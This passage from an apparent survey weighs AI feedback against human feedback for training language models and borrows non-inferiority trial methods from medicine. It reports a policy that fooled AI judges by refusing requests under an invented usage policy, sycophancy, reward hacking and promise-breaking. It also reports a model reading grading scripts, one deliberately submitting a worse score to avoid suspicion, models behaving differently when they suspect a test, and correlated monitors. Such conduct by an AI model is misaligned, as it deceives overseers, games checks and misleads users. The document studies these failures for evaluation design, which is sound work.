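of pairs, which is what Tao and Li found. An error rate of 27% is ordinary for human labels. Where the two disagreed, the reward model sided with OPT-125M 44% of the time and GPT-4 did so 46% of the time, so neither labeller was clearly better on those pairs. GPT-4 may have gained no advantage as a labeller because it had only a prompt to work from, while the smaller models had trained on this dataset.

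Both explanations are probably partly right. The second accounts well for the tie with human labels, and the first for how little harm the contradictory labels did. Neither gives a developer much reason to give up human feedback, because the small labeller, OPT-125M, had to learn from human labels. It may not have needed many, since the policy trained on its labels scored close to the human-feedback policy even when OPT-125M had learned from only a sixteenth of the dataset.

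### Random rewards that raised a maths score

According to the survey by Gupta and Joshi, rewarding correct answers raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small model specialised in mathematics, by 29.1 points on MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems. Rewarding answers at random raised it by 21.4 points, even though random rewards should teach a model nothing about which answers are correct.

Ignoring sampling error, random rewards would have passed a non-inferiority test with a margin of half the gain over the untrained model. Correct rewards gained 29.1 points, so that margin would be about 14.6, and random rewards fell 7.7 points short of correct ones. A random-reward control would have shown that only 7.7 points of the gain depended on the rewards being correct. Half of that gives a margin of about 3.9.

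The effect mostly did not carry over to other models. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse. The gains also largely disappeared on AIME 2025, a more recent maths contest.

Researchers disagree about the cause. Shao and colleagues, who reported the effect, pointed to clipping, a feature of the training algorithm that limits how far one update can change the probability of a word. Clipping leaves likely words more room to gain than unlikely ones, so even random updates could strengthen behaviors the model already had, such as reasoning in code. Other researchers suspected that the test questions were in the model's training data. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, the model could complete 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. On a benchmark without this contamination, only correct rewards gave stable gains.

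*Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) argues that both explanations are incomplete. Chen, Li and colleagues calculate that the bias from clipping is too small to be a useful signal, and they report gains from random rewards in Llama and QwQ models too. They think stronger models benefit because these models produce fewer wrong answers for a random reward to reinforce. They also cite Oertell and colleagues, who found no consistent improvement and attributed the reported gains to quirks of the algorithms and evaluations.

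Mao, Yu and colleagues argued in *Probe with Participation Trophies* (September 2026) that the starting model matters in a way its current accuracy doesn't capture. They took one copy of OLMo-2 from the end of its general training and another from slightly later, after it had begun to learn from more selective, task-focused text. They trained both copies on the same answers with the same random rewards, 16 times each. When the earlier copy had written the answers, it gained 0.6 points on average and the later copy gained 4.5. The test problems were synthetic, so memorised questions can't fully explain the result.

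The later copy's best run went from 13.5% to 80%, a gain of 66.5 points, while the average gain was 4.5 points. Researchers who trained each policy only once could have gotten that run and concluded that useless rewards caused a 66.5-point gain.

In October 2026, Gupta and Joshi still considered the cause unresolved, but they concluded that a benchmark older than the model can make any reward look useful. Preference training may not behave the same way. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, completely random labels made the policy worse than the baseline. A developer can check how a particular model responds by training it on random labels.

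### When human raters did notice

Human raters have detected the effect of a much smaller difference in labels. In an appendix, Lee and colleagues trained two summarising policies on labels from the same AI labeller, using a different prompt for each. The labels matched human choices on 76.1% of pairs with one prompt and 78.0% with the other. In a direct comparison, raters preferred summaries from the policy trained on the less accurate labels 41% of the time, or 45% after a correction for length.

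The difference looked smaller when the raters compared each policy with the SFT baseline. The two policies won 63% and 67% of those comparisons. Under the Bradley-Terry-Luce formula, those win rates imply that the better policy would win 54% of direct comparisons. It actually won 59%, or 55% after the length correction.

Comparing the human-feedback and AI-feedback policies directly also takes fewer comparisons. If the formula holds and win rates are around 65%, detecting a small difference takes roughly four times as many comparisons in total when each policy is compared only with the baseline. A trial should therefore compare the two policies with each other as well as with the baseline.

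This experiment is good evidence that raters could tell the two policies apart, but weaker evidence that the labels were the reason. There was only one policy for each prompt, and training runs differ by chance. The recipe that won 67% against the baseline here had won 71% in the main experiment, a difference as large as the one between the two prompts. In another comparison, labels that matched human preferences on only 62.7% of pairs lowered the win rate against the baseline by just 3 points. Lee and colleagues caution that two policies are too few for a general conclusion.

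### Policies that learn to fool the judge

An evaluation can be very sensitive and still rank policies wrongly. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues at Meta and Yale, 2026) provides a clear example. The researchers trained small judges to imitate the scores of a much larger reference model, gpt-oss-120b. Some judges gave a score immediately, while others wrote out their reasoning first. The researchers then used these judges to train policies.

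The policies trained with non-reasoning judges earned higher and higher scores from their own judge, but their scores from the reference judge eventually fell. This is ordinary reward hacking, and the reference judge detected it. The policies trained with reasoning judges kept earning higher scores from the reference judge, and those scores rose much faster after about 700 to 1,000 training steps.

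The researchers then read the outputs. A policy based on Llama 3.1 8B had stopped doing what users asked and was producing text that persuaded judges to give it high marks. It used the same strategy in all of the roughly 100 examples they inspected.

The strategy also worked on a judge that was not used in training. On the creative-writing section of Arena-Hard-V2, a benchmark in which GPT-4.1 compares models' answers, the policy beat the benchmark's standard opponent 89.6% of the time, compared with 85.2% for Gemini 2.5, a far more capable model. Liu, Yu and colleagues rewrote the reference judge's instructions several times to warn against the strategy, but the judge still failed to detect it.

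Agreement tests did not predict this. A 14-billion-parameter judge that didn't reason agreed with the reference judge slightly more (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.88) than a 4-billion-parameter judge that did (0.86). Yet the reference judge caught the failure that the non-reasoning judge led to and missed the one that the reasoning judge led to.

A degraded arm with reversed labels would probably not have exposed the problem either, because the judge could still tell ordinary good answers from ordinary bad ones. In a non-inferiority trial with this judge, such a policy could have appeared better than one trained on human feedback. People reading a few dozen outputs would probably have noticed what was wrong.

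Adding more AI judges helps less than it might seem. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading models, used as judges, provided only about as much information as two independent ones. If every pair of judges has the same correlation ρ between their errors, then n judges are worth

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges. For nine to be worth two, ρ must be about 0.44. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only 1/ρ, or about 2.3.

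A judge's accuracy can also fall as policies improve. One automatic checker in the survey rejected 68% of the wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% of those from a stronger one. Researchers therefore need to test a judge on outputs from the final policies, since accuracy measured on older answers may no longer hold.

### Favouritism, easy prompts and suspicion of a test

Models used as judges tend to favour text from their own family. Liu, Yu and colleagues used Qwen models as their small judges, so they chose a reference judge from another family. In a trial comparing AI feedback with human feedback, this bias probably favours AI feedback, because a policy trained on a model's preferences is likely to pick up some of them, and a judge from the same family may reward text that reflects them.

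Suppose the human-feedback policy's true win rate against the baseline is 70% and the AI-feedback policy's is 64%, but the judge's bias raises the AI-feedback policy's measured rate to 68%. With 5,000 comparisons for each policy, the confidence interval for the loss runs from about 0.2 to 3.8 points. AI feedback therefore passes a test with a 5-point margin, even though the true loss is 6 points. The judge could still separate both policies from the baseline and from a degraded arm, so the extra arms wouldn't reveal the bias. Human raters could reveal it by judging a large enough sample of the same answers and finding a bigger loss.

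An evaluation with many easy prompts can miss even a total loss of the benefit of feedback. Suppose a pass-or-fail benchmark has 1,000 prompts, 900 of which every policy answers correctly. On the other 100, the human-feedback policy succeeds 70 times, while the AI-feedback policy and the SFT baseline each succeed 50 times. The overall scores are 97%, 95% and 95%. AI feedback trails human feedback by 2 points, with a confidence interval from about 0.3 to 3.7, so it passes a 5-point non-inferiority margin despite no improvement over the SFT baseline. The baseline shows that this margin is too wide, because human feedback itself added only 2 points and the margin can't be larger than that.

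A rating scale also can't distinguish between policies that have all reached its highest score. In the experiments by Liu, Yu and colleagues, most policies trained with judges that didn't reason eventually received a 9, the highest possible score, from their own judge.

A model that suspects a test might behave better than it would in ordinary use, and this could also make two policies look alike.

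Suppose an AI-feedback policy misbehaves 10 percentage points more often than a human-feedback policy on prompts it doesn't classify as tests, and equally often on the rest. If both policies classify 90% of the evaluation's prompts as tests, the evaluation will measure a difference of only 1 point. Researchers would need to train a policy to misbehave only when a prompt looks like ordinary use, then check whether the evaluation detects the misbehavior, because reversed labels wouldn't test for this problem.

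### A checklist for benchmarks

Gupta and Joshi recommend several of these checks, including random-reward baselines and more than one family of models, for research on automatic checkers. A benchmark that compares human and AI feedback should meet all of the following conditions:

1. The human-feedback policy beats both the SFT baseline and a policy trained on coin-toss labels. The lower end of each confidence interval is above the non-inferiority margin.
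2. Scores fall as researchers reverse more of the labels. A degraded policy fails the non-inferiority test when careful human raters put its loss clearly above the margin.
3. The benchmark also catches a policy trained on labels with a patterned fault, such as rewarding agreement with users' mistakes.
4. These results hold across several training runs of each arm and at least two families of models.
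5. The prompts are newer than the models' training data, and hard enough that a loss as large as the margin would be visible.
6. Any AI judge comes from a different family than the labeller and the policies. On a sample of the final policies' outputs, blinded human raters find about the same difference between the arms as the judge does.
7. People read some of the highest-scoring outputs to check that they do what the user asked. The judge gives low marks to outputs that researchers have designed to fool it.
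8. The difference between the arms stays about the same when the prompts closely resemble ordinary use, and the benchmark catches a policy trained to misbehave only outside tests.

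## Behavioural audits: outcomes that benchmark scores miss

An evaluation that meets every condition on the checklist can detect a difference in what it measures, but it may measure the wrong thing. A policy can win more comparisons while becoming less honest or more dangerous. Medical researchers face the same problem when they judge a drug by a test result instead of by what happens to patients.

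### How heart drugs improved the wrong outcome

A surrogate endpoint is an event or measurement that researchers use in place of the outcome they care about, because they believe it is an early step towards that outcome. *Surrogate endpoints* (Ellenberg, 1993) gives high blood pressure as a good example. Lowering it brings a patient no immediate benefit, but trials have shown that doing so reduces heart attacks and strokes. Companies testing a new blood-pressure drug therefore only need to show that it lowers blood pressure.

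Premature heartbeats were a bad surrogate for sudden death after a heart attack. They are a warning sign of it, so doctors prescribed drugs to suppress them, without verified evidence that the drugs prevented sudden deaths, according to the *JCS/JHRS 2020 Guideline on Pharmacotherapy of Cardiac Arrhythmias*, from two Japanese cardiology societies.

In the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, investigators gave 755 heart attack survivors encainide or flecainide and 743 others a placebo. They stopped the trial early, after an average of ten months, because patients on the drugs were 2.5 times as likely to die (95% interval 1.6 to 4.5). A trial that counted only premature beats would probably have favoured the drugs. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* (Karakasis, Grigoriou and colleagues, 2026) argues that doctors later applied this result too broadly. Most of the patients had joined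 within 30 days of a heart attack, so the trial is much weaker evidence about people with stable heart disease.

A benchmark score is a surrogate for how a policy behaves with users, including when nobody is checking. Even if higher scores have gone with better behaviour among policies trained on human labels, that link may not hold for policies trained on AI labels, because AI labels are a different treatment. The link can fail badly, as it did in experiments by Liu, Yu and colleagues, where a policy fooled several AI judges into giving it high scores by refusing the user's request, inventing a usage policy that the request supposedly violated, and adding an assessment that the refusal was appropriate.

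### Sycophancy

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter users and agree with them when it shouldn't. It can raise a win rate because people may enjoy hearing that they are right, but it can also harm them. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than other people did, even when the actions involved deception or illegality. In their experiments with 2,405 people, sycophantic AI caused both harms named in the title.

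How often a model agrees with users is a poor measure of sycophancy, since users are often right. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin et al., 2026) instead counts inappropriate agreement, where a model validates a claim it should correct or qualify. Its test set, SycoDrift, has 3,298 messages whose claims are invalid, contested or impossible to verify. A judge model rates each answer on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation, then flags answers that fail to challenge a claim when they should.

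This judge matched the majority of three human labellers on 92% of 299 answers. Such checks are unusual, and *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) repeats a concern that researchers typically score sycophancy with automated judges not validated against human perception. Across 14 models, the rate of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.18% to 47.88%, so the test can separate models that differ widely.

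The choice of test matters a great deal. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) measured sycophancy after each stage of training in three families of open models. The table shows their results for one family, Tülu 3.

| What the test counts as sycophantic | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training |
|---|---|---|
| Giving up a correct answer when the user objects | 50.9% | 45.1% |
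| Siding with the user's stated opinions | 84.8% | 92.0% |
| Protecting the user's self-image when giving advice | 74.5% | 73.7% |

Preference training made the same model less sycophantic by the first measure and more sycophantic by the second. A developer who chose the measure after seeing these results could report either a decrease or an increase in sycophancy.

Across three models and three tests, preference training raised sycophancy in four of nine cases, by 4.2 points on average. Most of the sycophancy was already present after supervised fine-tuning. In a trial of AI feedback, both arms would start from the same fine-tuned model and inherit that sycophancy. A non-inferiority margin of 5 points would be wider than the increase preference training typically causes, so the margin for sycophancy has to be much tighter than the one for the win rate.

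An AI labeller's instructions can also create the problem. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude Opus write scoring rubrics for 20 attractive values, such as supportiveness and social harmony. The social harmony rubric rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong", even though the researchers' prompt hadn't mentioned sycophancy. For each value, they trained one copy of Llama 3.2 3B with a judge that emphasised it and another with a judge that favoured its opposite.

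After 1,000 training steps, the copies trained to show these values agreed inappropriately 39.88% of the time, compared with 36.93% for the other copies. The rate was higher for all 20 values. The gap was only 1.07 points at step 250, so a trial that stopped there would have missed most of it. However, the researchers had picked values likely to cause sycophancy. With 20 random values, the trained copies were more sycophantic for some values and less for others. The experiment shows how a reasonable-looking rubric can teach a policy to be sycophantic, but it doesn't measure how often developers write such rubrics.

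Human labels also create some pressure towards sycophancy. In Anthropic's helpful and harmless dialogues, people preferred the more agreeable answer in 35.5% of pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9%. Part of that preference is legitimate, because it was often strong where the user's claim was valid. Still, a trial should compare both arms with the SFT baseline, since AI feedback could match human feedback only because both had made the policy more sycophantic.

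### Groups whose preferences differ from the majority's

How much labellers favour agreeable answers seems to depend on who they are. When users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, voters on Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing models, favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points. In Community Alignment, a dataset with annotators from five countries, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that annotators favoured the less agreeable answer by 2.3 points. The prompts and answers also differed between the datasets, so differences between the annotators may not explain the whole gap.

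An overall win rate can hide a large loss for a minority. Suppose AI feedback lowers the win rate by 20 points for a group that makes up 10% of users and doesn't change it for everyone else. The average loss is 2 points, so a large enough trial with a 5-point margin would find AI feedback non-inferior. An AI labeller that applies one set of instructions to everybody could plausibly cause such a loss, but so could a narrow pool of human labellers.

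An audit of matched policies trained on human and AI labels should measure the loss in the worst-affected group, as judged by members of that group. If the two policies are truly equal and each wins about 70% of comparisons with the baseline, an 80% chance of ruling out a 5-point loss in win rate requires about 1,300 comparisons per policy in every group. No experiment found so far has done this.

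### Honesty and cheating under pressure

A factual benchmark can't separate a lie from an honest mistake. A better test of honesty gives the model a commitment or a piece of information, then gives it a reason to be dishonest. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) uses a coding task in which the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, then choose between keeping the promise and completing the task. In another of the paper's tests, the model faces negative consequences unless it falsifies regulatory reports.

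These tests also measure how a policy behaves as an agent, when it takes actions with tools instead of only answering. A policy could answer questions about honesty perfectly and still break a promise when that is the only way to finish a job. The researchers count what the model did, so the result doesn't depend on a judge's opinion of its prose.

An audit should count exploits of flaws in the reward separately, because an ordinary benchmark records a successful exploit as a success. Investigators can leave a known weakness in the test environment, such as a readable grading script, and record how often the policy uses it. On tasks designed to reveal whether a model seeks out the grader, versions of OpenAI's o3 model searched for or opened the grading script in up to a third of samples. Højmark and colleagues also cite METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, which detected more cheating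 in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software.

Some of this behaviour involves concealment. Anthropic reported that a version of its Claude Mythos model gained unauthorised access to a task's correct labels, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". A benchmark would have recorded a good but imperfect score.

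### Whether a model follows its developers or its grader

In the main experiment of a July 2026 study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, Højmark and colleagues investigated why a model behaves well. A model might aim to do what its developers intend, or it might aim for high scores from the grader, the automated process that scores its outputs. The researchers call the second kind of model a reward-seeker. Both kinds behave the same as long as the grader rewards what the developers want.

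To tell the two aims apart, the researchers put them in conflict. They wrote thousands of fictional memos, articles and transcripts in which the grader's preferences contradicted those of OpenAI's leadership, those of the users or, as a control, EU law. They fine-tuned one copy of a model on these documents and a second copy on a set with the preferences swapped. None of the documents showed how a model responded, so the models had no behaviour to imitate. The researchers didn't put the preferences in the prompt, which would have been simpler, because the model might have recognised that it was being tested.

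Most of the preferences were about trivial matters of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. If R₁ is how often the model uses double quotes when the grader prefers them and the other party doesn't, and R₂ is how often it uses them when the preferences are swapped, the measure of reward-seeking is

gap = ln(R₁ / (1 − R₁)) − ln(R₂ / (1 − R₂))

A positive gap means the grader's preference had more influence. The logarithms keep changes visible when a rate is close to 0% or 100%.

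The researchers applied this to four checkpoints, or saved copies, from a reinforcement learning run that trained o3 for capabilities, with no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the gap in the grader's favour grew from the early checkpoint to the late one, whichever party the grader was paired with. When neither party was the grader, the gap between them changed little, so the later checkpoints had not simply become more responsive to fictional documents.

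They then repeated the experiment with honesty instead of coding style. The table shows how often each checkpoint broke its promise to the supervisor. In each column, the documents described OpenAI's leadership as preferring the opposite of what the grader preferred.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

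The difference between the columns grew from 16 percentage points to 78. An evaluator who saw only the right-hand column would conclude that further training had made the model more honest, because the rate at which it broke its promise fell from 24% to 9%. The left-hand column shows that this honesty depended on what the grader was supposed to reward.

This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can produce reward-seeking, but it comes from a single training run and mostly short coding tasks. On two of the four main coding tests, the increase was smaller and the evidence was mixed. Fine-tuning on the documents may also have changed the models in unintended ways, although the researchers examined several alternative explanations and none accounted for the trend.

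Reward-seeking is one kind of hidden objective, a goal that a model pursues without revealing it. An audit for hidden objectives needs a check, like the degraded-feedback arm, to show that it can find one. Højmark and colleagues trained one copy of the open model gpt-oss-120b to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. Their method identified the right party every time on short Python tasks. On the other three tests, it failed for the copy trained to please users, which seemed to lean slightly towards the grader when the grader and users conflicted.

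The method also worked on a version of gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research, a safety research organisation, had trained until it cheated by editing the files that tested its code. The difference in the grader's favour rose from 33 percentage points in the original model to 86 in the cheating one. With Kimi K2.5, another open model, it rose only from 2 to 15. If such an audit finds nothing in a new model, the model may have no hidden aim, or the documents may have failed to change its beliefs. A negative result should therefore count only slightly in a policy's favour, though a positive one should count heavily against it.

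### Why the labeller matters when scores are equal

Suppose one policy has learned to produce whatever people approve of, and another has learned to produce whatever a model approves of. They get the same score on an evaluation if people and the model approve of the same answers to its prompts, but they behave differently on tasks where people and the model can be fooled in different ways.

For example, a model might claim to have checked a calculation when it hasn't. A hurried person may accept the claim because it sounds confident, while an AI labeller repeats the calculation and rejects the claim. On another task, an AI labeller may accept an invented usage policy that any person would find absurd. AI feedback could therefore be safer in the first case and more dangerous in the second, but equal scores on ordinary prompts would not reveal either weakness. An AI judge that shares the AI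 labeller's weaknesses would also accept the invented policy, so it would miss the problem even if the evaluation included such tasks.

Højmark and colleagues did not compare human and AI labellers, and the o3 run trained on automated grading of tasks, which may encourage reward-seeking more than preference training does. Their result shows that a good score can depend on who a model expects to grade it, not that AI feedback is worse. Investigators should therefore test both policies while varying the expected grader. They could use the same method, with documents that give human and AI labellers opposite preferences.

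### Non-inferior safety and the arithmetic of rare harm

The EMA's draft treats non-inferior safety as a separate objective from efficacy. Investigators must show that the new treatment doesn't raise the risk of an adverse reaction by an unacceptable amount. They may compare it with the active control, a placebo or no treatment. For AI feedback, the SFT baseline is a useful second comparison, because preference training may introduce a harm that the baseline lacked.

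Showing that a serious failure is rare takes many trials. If a policy fails with probability p, the chance of no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives an upper limit of about 3/n, known as the "rule of three". A policy that produces no dangerous answers in 3,000 trials might still produce them at a rate of nearly 1 in 1,000. With the 2.5% error rate that non-inferiority trials use, the limit is about 1 in 800.

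If neither policy fails in an audit, that is weak evidence that they are equally safe. Suppose the human-feedback policy fails on average once in 10,000 requests and the AI-feedback policy twice. With 3,000 trials each, there is about a 41% chance that neither policy fails, even though AI feedback has doubled the risk.

To rule out an increase of δ when both policies truly fail at rate p, the number of trials per arm is about

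n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2p(1 − p) / δ²

where 1.96 corresponds to a one-sided error rate of 2.5% and 0.84 to 80% power. Ruling out a doubling from 1 in 10,000 means setting both p and δ to 0.0001, which gives about 157,000 trials per arm. Each arm would then produce only about 16 failures.

That calculation uses a fixed margin of one extra failure per 10,000. If the investigators don't know the human-feedback policy's failure rate in advance and want to show that the AI-feedback policy fails less than twice as often, they need about 330,000 trials per arm, because they have to estimate both rates.

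A model can easily answer 157,000 prompts, but someone then has to find the 16 failures among the answers. An automated judge that wrongly flags 1% of safe answers would raise about 1,570 false alarms. People could review every flagged answer, but they would not see the failures the judge missed. The prompts also have to be varied, because asking the same 100 questions 1,570 times each reveals little about how the model answers other questions.

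Investigators can run fewer trials by using prompts that provoke the failure more often. If the failure rate rises to 1 in 100, ruling out a doubling takes only about 1,550 trials per arm. The result then applies to ordinary use only if the ratio of the policies' failure rates is about the same there, which is harder to verify. Surrogate endpoints pose a similar problem, though provoked failures are much closer to the real harm than a win rate is.

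When a trial of the necessary size is impossible, the EMA wants investigators to acknowledge that they can't demonstrate the claim to the expected standard, rather than choose whatever margin is achievable. A developer with 3,000 safety prompts should likewise report the bound of about 1 in 1,000 and make no claim about rarer harms.

### When every safeguard is a similar model

A developer who replaces human labellers may already use models to evaluate the policy before release and monitor it afterwards. Replacing the labellers could then remove the last human check, and measuring only the policy wouldn't capture the added risk.

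*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) illustrates this with ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time. If their failures are independent, all ten fail together once in 10 billion cases. If they always fail together, they do so once in 10 cases, so ten safeguards protect no better than one.

Even partly shared weaknesses can let far more bad behaviour past a set of models. Suppose a labeller, an evaluator and a monitor each miss 10% of a certain kind of bad behaviour. If their errors are independent, one case in 1,000 gets past all three. But if half of each model's misses come from a weakness that all three share, about one case in 20 does.

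Some evidence suggests that errors overlap across models. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that judges from different companies were about as correlated as judges from the same company, so using another company's evaluator may help less than developers hope.

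The forecasting figure probably exaggerates the problem. Each error is the forecast minus the outcome, so a surprising event produces an error in the same direction for every forecaster. Two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any particular weakness. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues more generally that estimates of excess agreement between models can virtually disappear, depending on how the analyst defines independence and which models and questions they choose.

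Average correlation is also the wrong measure here. According to *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026), correlations between pairs of judges can't show how often all the judges are wrong at once, and a panel can't detect an error that all its judges endorse. Investigators can measure joint failure directly by planting known instances of bad behaviour and counting how many the labeller, the evaluator and the monitor all miss. They should do this once with human labellers and once with AI labellers.

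Human feedback may be worth keeping even if it is less accurate than AI feedback. Dung and Mai argue that a less reliable safeguard can be more valuable than a more reliable one if it fails in different situations. But human and AI feedback may fail in the same situations, because models learn from human writing and labels and may have picked up some of people's blind spots.

### Whether any substitute could pass so many tests

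A developer could reasonably object that a trial requiring AI feedback to pass on every one of a long list of outcomes is designed to fail. Suppose AI feedback is exactly as good as human feedback on 15 outcomes, and each test has 80% power. If the tests are independent, AI feedback will pass all 15 only 3.5% of the time.

For example, in *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*, Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained four small models on mathematics and coding, then tested whether 15 aspects of alignment had stayed within 5 points of where they started. With reinforcement learning, the gentler of their two main methods, 47 of the 60 results were equivalent to the original, 10 were inconclusive and 3 had shifted. This method would fail if every result had to be equivalent.

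Two of the three shifts, however, were improvements. The model refused more harmful requests that used tricks to get around its safeguards, and it endorsed fewer stereotypes. The third shift was harmful, because the model invented more answers about things that don't exist. Elcock and colleagues used an equivalence test, which counted the two improvements against the method. A non-inferiority test would have left one clear failure and the inconclusive results, which larger samples might resolve.

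Larger samples also resolve much of the general objection. Raising the power of each test from 80% to 99% takes about 2.3 times as many trials, and an equally good substitute then passes all 15 tests 86% of the time. That increase is practical for sycophancy or the win rate, but less so for a harm that already needs 157,000 trials per arm.

Dropping outcomes after seeing the results would be worse than keeping a long list. If AI feedback were worse than human feedback by exactly the margin on all 15 outcomes, and so unacceptable on each, it would still pass at least one of 15 independent tests 32% of the time. A developer who could choose which outcome to publish could therefore often report a success. To prevent this, the EMA requires investigators to specify multiple objectives in advance and to control the overall error rate for the conclusions they draw.

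As a practical compromise, investigators can rank the outcomes in advance and require AI feedback to pass on only a few, such as general helpfulness, honesty under pressure and serious harm. With three required outcomes and 95% power for each, AI feedback that is as good as human feedback passes all three about 86% of the time. Investigators can then test sycophancy and the worst-affected group in a fixed order and stop at the first failure, which keeps the chance of any false claim in the sequence at 2.5%. Audits for hidden objectives are still too unreliable to be required, but investigators should publish them and explain any alarming result.

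Ordering the outcomes involves a value judgement. A developer whose model serves many countries might include results for the worst-affected group among the required outcomes, while one whose model only writes code might not. If AI feedback fails on one outcome, the developer could still use it elsewhere and keep human labels for the prompts where it failed.

Investigators can check whether the list of outcomes is too strict by training a second policy on fresh human labels and testing it against the first human-feedback policy in the same way. If the second policy often fails to show non-inferiority, the trial is too small or the margins are too tight. If it passes and the AI-feedback policy doesn't, the number of outcomes doesn't explain the AI-feedback policy's failure.

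## Deployed systems and incidents: how each kind of feedback has fared

Developers adopted AI feedback without a trial like this, and many people now use models trained with it. The record of these models is also evidence, though weaker than an experiment would provide. It includes a well-documented failure in which human feedback played a part, which raises the question of whether matching human feedback is good enough.

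### Who supplies the preferences now

AI feedback has replaced human labels most completely in open models, whose developers publish their training recipes. One example is OLMo 3, from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). According to the technical report *Olmo 3* (2025), Ai2 built preference pairs for its reasoning model by using a strong model, Qwen3-32B, to write the preferred answer to each prompt and a much smaller one, Qwen3-0.6B, to write the rejected answer. Ai2 assumed that the larger model's answer was better, so no person or model had to compare the two. Later, during reinforcement learning, an AI judge scored answers to open-ended questions, while automatic checks covered mathematics and code.

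*Kimi K2* (2025) describes how the Chinese company Moonshot AI used a version of its open model Kimi K2 as a critic, which compared pairs of the model's own answers using written rubrics. Moonshot's staff wrote some of these rubrics for particular kinds of prompt. Moonshot first trained the critic on a mixture of public and in-house preference data, so some of the labels it learned from may have come from people. The company also kept training the critic on tasks with checkable answers, to tie its judgement of essays and advice to something verifiable.

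Anthropic uses both human and AI feedback. It trains its Claude models to follow a long document called a constitution. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) has human lead authors but also lists "several Claude models" as authors. When Anthropic published the text in January 2026, it explained that Claude uses the constitution to produce training data for later versions, including AI feedback in the form of rankings of possible responses.

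Anthropic still pays people for preference labels. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, crowd workers select preferred answers, evaluate safety and try to provoke bad behaviour. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), a disclosure for the EU market, adds that the company may train on chats that users report with the thumbs buttons. Anthropic does not say how many preferences came from people and how many from models.

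People also check samples of the model's behaviour, but most of the review is automated. For the alignment assessment of Opus 5, experts read hundreds of transcripts, while automated summaries covered more than a million training transcripts. Anthropic also had another of its models, Claude Mythos 5, review a draft of the assessment. Mythos 5 judged the draft honest but pointed out that it didn't discuss how Opus 5 behaves when it directs other AI agents.

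OpenAI's equivalent of the constitution is the Model Spec. Dozens of employees have written parts of it, and public feedback has led to many changes, according to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026). The company has no single method for training models to follow it. OpenAI's *Deliberative Alignment* (Guan et al., 2024) describes one method, in which a judge model scores answers against the relevant safety rules, so nobody has to write example answers.

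OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists data generated by earlier GPT models, users' interactions with ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex, and material created by vendors and experienced professionals. The summary doesn't identify who or what supplied the preferences.

AI feedback has therefore replaced most human preference labels in these two open recipes, and an unknown share at Anthropic and OpenAI. People still write most of the principles. This gives them a lot of influence, because one sentence in a rubric, including a mistaken one, can affect every label.

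### What successful products can show

These models show that developers can use AI feedback to train assistants that people find useful. But they don't establish that AI feedback is non-inferior, because no developer appears to have published a comparison with the same model trained on human labels alone. Claude Opus 5, for example, might have been better or worse with more human labels.

In one experiment that isolates the effect of a reward, OpenAI replaced 5% of a model's usual reinforcement learning data with conversations written by a language model (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, 2026). The conversations tested traits such as truthfulness and fairness, and the model earned rewards for meeting each conversation's criteria for a good answer.

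This model did better than a baseline trained with the same amount of computing on 44 of 53 other evaluations, with an average gain of 9.1 points across all 53. Thirty of the improvements were statistically significant, as were three declines. The model also refused 2.7% of everyday requests, compared with 1.5% for the baseline. Refusals don't explain most of the improvement. On questions that neither model refused, it still beat the baseline on 19 of 20 evaluations.

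Jagadeesh and colleagues then trained another model on the same conversations but rewarded it for general helpfulness and following instructions. It showed no significant improvement on any of ten representative evaluations, whereas the original rewards had significantly improved seven. This is good evidence that the improvement came from the choice of reward and not just from the new conversations. However, both rewards were presumably automated, so the experiment compares two kinds of AI feedback. To compare AI feedback with human feedback, they would have needed a third model, trained on people's judgements of answers to the same conversations.

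Comparisons between successive products are much harder to interpret. In a simulation based on 54,218 of OpenAI's internal coding tasks, an AI monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for GPT-6 Astra and 73 times for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. But OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports alignment improvements at many stages, from the composition of pre-training data to the grading of answers during reinforcement learning. The drop can't show how much any one change helped, or whether OpenAI replaced any human feedback with AI feedback.

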